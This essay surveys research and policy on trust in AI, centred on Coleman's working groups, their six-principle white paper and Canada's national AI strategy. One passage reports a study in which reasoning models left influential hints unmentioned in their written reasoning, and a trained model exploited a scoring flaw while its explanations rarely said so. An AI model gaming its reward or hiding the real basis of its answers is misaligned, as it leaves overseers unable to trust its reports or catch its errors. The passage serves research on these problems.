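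Much of this disagreement depends on whether trust is an attitude or a relationship. If it is an attitude, as Lee and See thought, then people can trust AI, since many report that they do, and the question is whether they should. If it is a relationship that requires someone who can be held to an obligation, Katz is right, and a questionnaire about trust in a chatbot measures something else. Matthew da Mota, who studies how libraries and archives adopt AI, called the debate about trustworthy AI "flawed" because people assume they agree on what trust means.

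One response to Katz is that trust attaches to the people and institutions behind a system. The patient trusts the company that wrote the app, or the health service that recommended it, and either could betray the patient by selling transcripts of the sessions. This explains why users feel wronged by software, and it directs the complaint to somebody who can answer it. But a company may not know how its own model will behave. An honest and careful developer can release a system that gives a suicidal user harmful advice, so the product needs testing even when trust in the developer is well placed.

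### "An ongoing negotiation"

Coleman took the group's unfinished paper to Paris, where the institute held a roundtable on February 11, 2025, as an official side event of the AI Action Summit. Canada's own bill had died five weeks earlier, though the country signed the Council of Europe's AI convention at the summit. Da Mota, also on the panel, distinguished "trustworthy" machines from the trust between people and the institutions that use those machines. Donato Ricci of the Sciences Po médialab, a research laboratory in Paris, said AI should be studied as a series of interactions in particular settings. Katharina Zügel presented the Forum on Information and Democracy's voluntary certificate for AI in the public interest.

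According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Coleman said that "trust is not an object but an ongoing negotiation". She meant that people keep reassessing whom they trust, and that an AI system enters relationships that already exist. Someone who has fought with a benefits office for years will probably judge its new software by that experience. Coleman also claimed that once an AI system is in use, trust in it depends more on how the public sees the institutions and people running it than on its technical reliability.

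The institute's account offers no survey, experiment or case study for either claim. The first is easy to believe, since most people have lost trust in someone and occasionally regained it. A survey that the Government of Canada cited when promoting AIDA gives the second some indirect support. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought AI could harm society, but 71% thought it could be trusted if public authorities regulated it. Institutions evidently matter to people, but the survey doesn't show that they matter more than reliability. Showing that would require a comparison, such as asking people about the same system with different error rates and different operators.

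The word "negotiation" also overstates the bargaining power people have in many of these relationships. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers can bargain and walk away, but a person whose benefits depend on a risk score can do neither. The panel also concluded that trust is an action that people continually perform and reappraise. The 2024 article had called it an attitude, which means someone can comply resentfully without trusting. If trust is an action, it is hard to distinguish from reliance.

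On March 5, 2025, Coleman presented the work at the Schwartz Reisman Institute's seminar in Toronto. The abstract on the institute's event page is more precise than the Paris slogan. It describes trust in an AI system as involving the perceived legitimacy of the outputs and the trustworthiness of the developer, the institution deploying the system, and the administrators who manage its use. A hospital, for example, might have excellent software from a reputable company and still deserve little trust if nobody on the ward knows when to override it.

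The wording is also partly compatible with Katz's view, because it treats trustworthiness as a quality of people and organisations and describes outputs as having only a "perceived legitimacy". Perception is a weak standard for outputs, because a system can seem legitimate and be wrong. The abstract also proposes that countries converge on standards for assessing AI risk. Those standards could provide the missing test if they measured errors as well as opinions.

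### A talk on transparency at Irvine

Coleman next planned a talk at the University of California, Irvine. The university cancelled the first date and listed the talk again in 2025, with a new abstract and an option to attend online. The second listing is only an announcement, so it is uncertain whether Coleman gave the talk.

In the first abstract in *Between Model and World*, Coleman asks what people gain from the apparent transparency of reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. She also asks what world view, if any, these models have. She calls this their "theory of mind", although psychologists normally use the term for the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others.

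In the second abstract, Coleman focuses on "ground truth", the reference answers against which developers train or score a model. Somebody has to choose those answers, so she argues that they reflect decisions about what will count as true. She adds that the move to large-scale unsupervised training has obscured this debate and replaced it with grand claims about machine intelligence. In 2021, by contrast, she saw unsupervised learning as a way out of the faults of labelled data. She now seems to regard missing labels as a problem too, because critics can find and dispute a label.

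Researchers have run experiments on the question in the first abstract. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would have mentioned this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

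In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, fewer than 2% of its written explanations mentioned this.

These models date from early 2025, and multiple-choice questions don't always require much reasoning. The written steps may reveal more on harder tasks, where a model needs them to reach an answer. A chain of thought can still be useful evidence when it contains something suspicious, but finding nothing suspicious is much less reassuring. A loan officer who reads a model's tidy reasons for refusing an applicant could miss the reason that led to the refusal.

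## The 2026 white paper and the international working group on trust

Coleman's first trust group published its white paper, *Trust in human–artificial intelligence interactions: A multidisciplinary approach* (2026), almost two years late. The paper probably came out in late May or June, because the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* page lists it between an item on the institute's May 13 annual conference and news of the summer conferences. By then the larger AI & Trust Working Group had finished, or nearly finished, its year of meetings.

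### Six principles

Coleman led the paper, which compares how different disciplines understand trust and derives a framework of six principles: reliability and competence; contextual awareness; transparency, accountability and legitimacy; fairness and integrity; resilience; and relational dynamics. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group* page, these principles shape how trust is "built, maintained, and broken", and reliable performance alone is not enough for trust.

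Parts of the list resemble a model that is well known in organisational research. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge others' trustworthiness by their ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the person trusting them. Coleman's framework has close counterparts to ability and integrity but no heading for benevolence, which is reasonable because software has no goodwill. It puts more emphasis on a system's surroundings, such as where people use it and who is accountable for it.

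Comparing disciplines helps prevent misunderstandings. An engineer who calls a system trustworthy may mean that it rarely fails, while a lawyer may mean that somebody is liable when it does. But a map of concepts can't establish how much each principle matters to the people who use a system. Establishing that would take the kind of comparison that Coleman's claims in Paris also lacked.

### A therapy chatbot as an illustration

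Suppose a provincial health service offers a chatbot to people with mild depression who are waiting for a therapist. This illustration takes each principle in its ordinary sense, but it is close to real policy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute has published a separate brief on regulating therapy chatbots in Canada, which warns that without proper oversight they could mislead and harm users.

Reliability and competence come first, and an average score can hide serious failures. If 20 of 1,000 test conversations involved a risk of suicide, a chatbot that missed all 20 but handled the rest well would score 98%. The service would therefore have to report the dangerous cases separately.

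Contextual awareness covers both what a message means and where the patient is. "I can't do this any more" could come from a student before an exam or from someone whose partner has just died. Telling either of them to go to the nearest emergency department is poor advice if that department is a flight away.

Transparency, accountability and legitimacy share a heading, but the service could meet one of these demands and fail the others. It might tell patients that they are talking to software, yet have no clinician who is responsible for its advice. Legitimacy depends on whether the service had the right to make the choice at all. Patients might accept the chatbot as extra help but object if managers had used it to justify cutting therapists' jobs.

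Fairness means the chatbot should work equally well in French and English, and for a seventy-year-old farmer and a student. Integrity is more about the organisations involved. If the service promises that the supplier won't use the sessions to sell anything, it has to keep that promise when the contract comes up for renewal.

Resilience matters when something breaks. For example, the supplier might update the model overnight, and the chatbot might start agreeing with patients' bleakest thoughts. A resilient service would notice quickly, return to the old version or open a telephone line, and tell the patients who had received the bad advice.

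Relational dynamics are the least familiar item on the list. A patient who talks to the chatbot every night may stop calling friends, or may later find a human therapist slow and impatient by comparison. Power matters too, because a patient facing a nine-month wait cannot easily refuse the chatbot.

Privacy is not one of the six headings, though many patients would probably put it near the top. The service could cover it under integrity or accountability, but somebody would have to remember to include it.

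### Conflicts between principles

Accountability and relational dynamics conflict in this example. If clinicians can read the conversations, they can catch and correct dangerous advice. But the service then has to tell patients that someone may be reading, and some of them will hold back what they most need to say. If nobody can read the conversations, patients may speak more freely, but nobody is checking the advice they get.

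A compromise is to let clinicians read only the conversations that the software flags as risky. This protects most patients' privacy, but no clinician will see a crisis that the software fails to flag. The service could add a random sample of unflagged conversations, though this would further reduce patients' candour. The right sample size depends on how to weigh missed crises against privacy, which the principles do not specify.

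Engineers have found similar conflicts inside the models themselves. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that methods for fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability tend to interact harmfully when combined, which can reduce trust. A well-known example is differential privacy, which limits how much any single person's record can affect a model, partly by adding random noise during training. Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that this reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data. A therapy chatbot trained this way could therefore protect its patients' records better but work less well for a small language community.

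Some items on the list are easier to measure than others. The health service can count missed crises, compare error rates in French and English, and time how long a distressed patient waits for a human. Legitimacy would be much harder to measure, since a satisfaction survey would show only whether patients regard the service as legitimate.

Economists take another approach and observe what people do. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviews experiments from 2020 to 2026 on privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and efficiency, and finds that they challenge simple accounts of "algorithm aversion", the idea that people avoid advice because it comes from a machine. Irlenbusch treats appropriate reliance as the goal, so following bad advice counts as a failure. Similar experiments could test some of Coleman's principles, for instance by varying who is accountable for a system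 and checking whether people get better at telling its good advice from its bad.

An unsigned summary of the white paper, reposted by Reyes, describes trust as something no single metric can capture. This is sensible because a single score would let excellent uptime offset missed suicides. But an official who gives up the single score needs several others, a minimum for each, and someone with the authority to decide when they conflict. The institute's short account of the framework includes none of these. As it stands, the list is more useful for finding questions a health service has forgotten to ask than for deciding whether the chatbot should go live.

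### Other accounts of trust in AI

Everett, Claessens and colleagues published another set of six principles at almost the same time, in a review of the psychology of trust in AI titled *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026). They hold that trust in AI is inferred, concerns both morality and performance, is specific to the agent, varies between individuals and is strategically motivated. They also distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour.

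Coleman's list names things that a developer or a health service could try to get right, whereas the equally long list from Everett and colleagues describes how trust works in the person who does or doesn't feel it. On both lists, trust depends on more than performance. The psychologists' list also explains why a service could satisfy all of Coleman's principles and still fail to win its patients' trust. If people infer trustworthiness, they infer it from what they can observe, and a patient can observe a chatbot's warm tone far more easily than its record with suicidal users.

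The same gap worries a University of Michigan group that resembles Coleman's. Since 2023, the Michigan group has brought together faculty from fields including computer science, history, psychology and philosophy. Its working paper, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2026), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has a subtitle about why interacting with generative AI "feels so safe yet remains so risky". Coleman and her colleagues had noted the reverse in 2024, using airport security as an example. For chatbots, the problem the Michigan group describes seems more pressing.

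In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object that the dominant approach, which they illustrate with the European Union's framework for "Trustworthy AI", treats trust as a property that people can design, evaluate and govern by set criteria. In their view, this leaves out how people come to trust and how culture shapes the experience. They describe trust as a moral relationship instead.

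Coleman also calls trust relational and continually changing, but a list of principles for trustworthy systems is close to what Amugongo and colleagues criticise. The case for criteria is strongest when something has gone wrong. If the chatbot harms a patient, a tribunal needs a standard set beforehand to decide whether the service fell short. But experts can write every criterion without meeting a patient, and may then test the chatbot thoroughly for things patients don't care about.

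Both sides of the disagreement accept that principles can guide the work, since Amugongo and colleagues propose their own and want developers to build them into common development methods. But calling the relationship moral raises the question of who owes what to whom, which was also at issue in Rachel Katz's doubt about trusting machines.

### The AI & Trust Working Group

The larger group began with an open call in 2025, which the Knowledge Media Design Institute also carried. The organisers wrote in the call that there was "no established framework for how or why society should trust AI". They asked applicants for a statement of interest and a writing sample, and promised a "productively adversarial" approach across several kinds of values, from personal to political. The group met monthly from September 2025 to May 2026, in person and online, to hear and discuss research presentations.

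The institute says the working group has 65 members, and its page lists 65 people besides Coleman. A release about the white paper puts the number at over 70, perhaps because it counts organisers or guests. The members fall into three clusters of similar size. One deals with governance and institutional design, another with law, rights and justice, and the third with communities and wellbeing, including health and education.

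Most members are academics, from an undergraduate to senior professors, but the list also includes people from Meta, the Canadian AI company Cohere, Scotiabank and Boston Consulting Group. The public sector members include officials from the Government of Ontario and the Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates the province's financial markets. Nobody on the list works for a Canadian federal department. Company staff know how firms build and buy AI systems, which academics often have to guess. Their employers also have an interest in what counts as trustworthy, so the group should explain how it handled disagreements if it publishes any standards.

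The institute says the group represents Canada, the United States, Mexico, South America, Europe, Africa and Australia. But about half of the members have Canadian affiliations, and none of the universities listed is in Mexico, South America or Africa. A person's employer is a poor guide to where they come from or what they study. Still, one of the questions in the call was how trust works across cultures and where power is unequal, and Amugongo and colleagues would probably want to know who took part in discussing it.

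Some members had already taken positions on the group's central problem. Bran Knowles of Lancaster University argued with John Richards in 2021 that the public distrusts AI because it lacks a well-developed system of regulation. On this view, making one chatbot more transparent to its users does little for public trust, just as most airline passengers depend on inspectors and never read a maintenance log. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has warned that people will mistake AI services for friends because the services talk like people, and that companies will exploit the mistake. Both arguments support Coleman's emphasis on institutions, and Schneier's also suggests that a public service should sometimes make its chatbot less friendly.

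The organisers held a one-day workshop in Toronto on March 25, 2026, after first planning it for the fall of 2025. Four researchers gave keynotes: Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University; Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute; Peter Lewis of Ontario Tech University; and Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa. After a panel discussion and lunch, participants split into smaller groups, with an hour for "Mapping for trust" and another for "Solutions for trust". The short time for solutions suggests that the workshop was meant mainly to set an agenda.

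The money came from a Plum Foundation gift, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Gagan Gill of CIFAR helped open the workshop. The federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI, so the programme gives Coleman's group a link to the government that its members do not provide.

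Participants were to produce case studies, joint publications and a public report for policymakers. In November 2026, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's list of recent news included no such report. Academic groups often publish a year or more after their last meeting, as the first trust group did, so the report may still appear.

### Trust in Canada's national AI strategy

Coleman and her co-authors recommend making AI systems trustworthy instead of trying to raise public trust in them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued similarly about public institutions in the early 2000s, saying that more trust is a poor aim in itself because some people and organisations don't deserve it. If the therapy chatbot fails to recognise when patients are suicidal, a campaign that persuades more people to confide in it will do harm. Fixing the chatbot helps patients even if surveys never show a rise in trust.

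The recommendation has a drawback, because a good system may not help anyone if people don't trust it. Patients can't test the system themselves, so a health service has to give them evidence they can understand and check, such as published results from an outside examiner. Raising trust this way is consistent with the white paper's advice, provided the evidence could also have been unfavorable.

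According to *The Missing Pillar* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026), the federal government bases its national strategy, *AI for All* (2026), on the reasoning that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems and 44th for AI literacy. Only 12% of businesses have adopted AI, and the government wants to raise that to 60% by 2034.

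Both the reasoning and the ranking have weaknesses. People can rely on a system without trusting it, so adoption can rise without any rise in trust. And a rank of 42nd doesn't show whether Canadians are too suspicious or people elsewhere are too easily impressed. Coleman's approach would require the government to find out first how good the systems are.

Bélisle-Pipon, who works on health ethics at Simon Fraser University, makes much the same criticism. The strategy provides $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute and sets up a Trusted AI Certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products. Bélisle-Pipon calls these measures and the accompanying legislation "trust signals" that are only as good as the practices behind them. According to Bélisle-Pipon, the strategy includes no money for the people and committees who would decide whether a particular use of AI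 is appropriate. As a remedy, Bélisle-Pipon proposes setting aside a fixed share, even 2%, of the budget of every AI mission and data project.

The label is too broad, since an institute that tests models can find unnoticed faults, and a law can compel a company to fix them. But Bélisle-Pipon's examples from hospitals give it some support. The strategy promotes an AI scribe that records consultations and writes the notes. The scribe has let some emergency physicians in Alberta see up to 20% more patients per shift. According to Bélisle-Pipon, the strategy sets no standard for patients' consent to the recording and does not settle where the recordings go. The scribe may do well on Coleman's principle of reliability, but these questions of transparency and accountability remain open.

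Certification will run into a related difficulty, because a certifier can test a product's error rate before anyone buys it, but contextual awareness, accountability and relational dynamics depend heavily on the buyer. The same therapy chatbot could be acceptable in a clinic where a nurse follows up every alert and dangerous in one where the alerts go to an inbox nobody reads, yet a certificate for the product would cover both. If the government wants the label to mean what patients will assume it means, it will also have to certify how an organisation uses the product, and repeat the check after major updates.

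Someone also has to be able to carry out the checks. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *AI for All Needs Assurance for All* argues for treating independent assessment as public infrastructure, because institutions without it will have to accept foreign suppliers' word that their models are safe. In a round-up of reactions reposted by Unpublished, Maroussia Lévesque, a former analyst at Global Affairs Canada, said that the strategy leaves people "on the receiving end of AI systems unprotected".

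Coleman's framework could help here as a list of what an assessor should examine, once someone has added tests and minimum standards. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the most natural place to do this, since its research programme has already funded some of the group's work. In November 2026, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's news list included no report that anyone had adopted or piloted the framework. The institute's plan lists such use as one of its measures of success.
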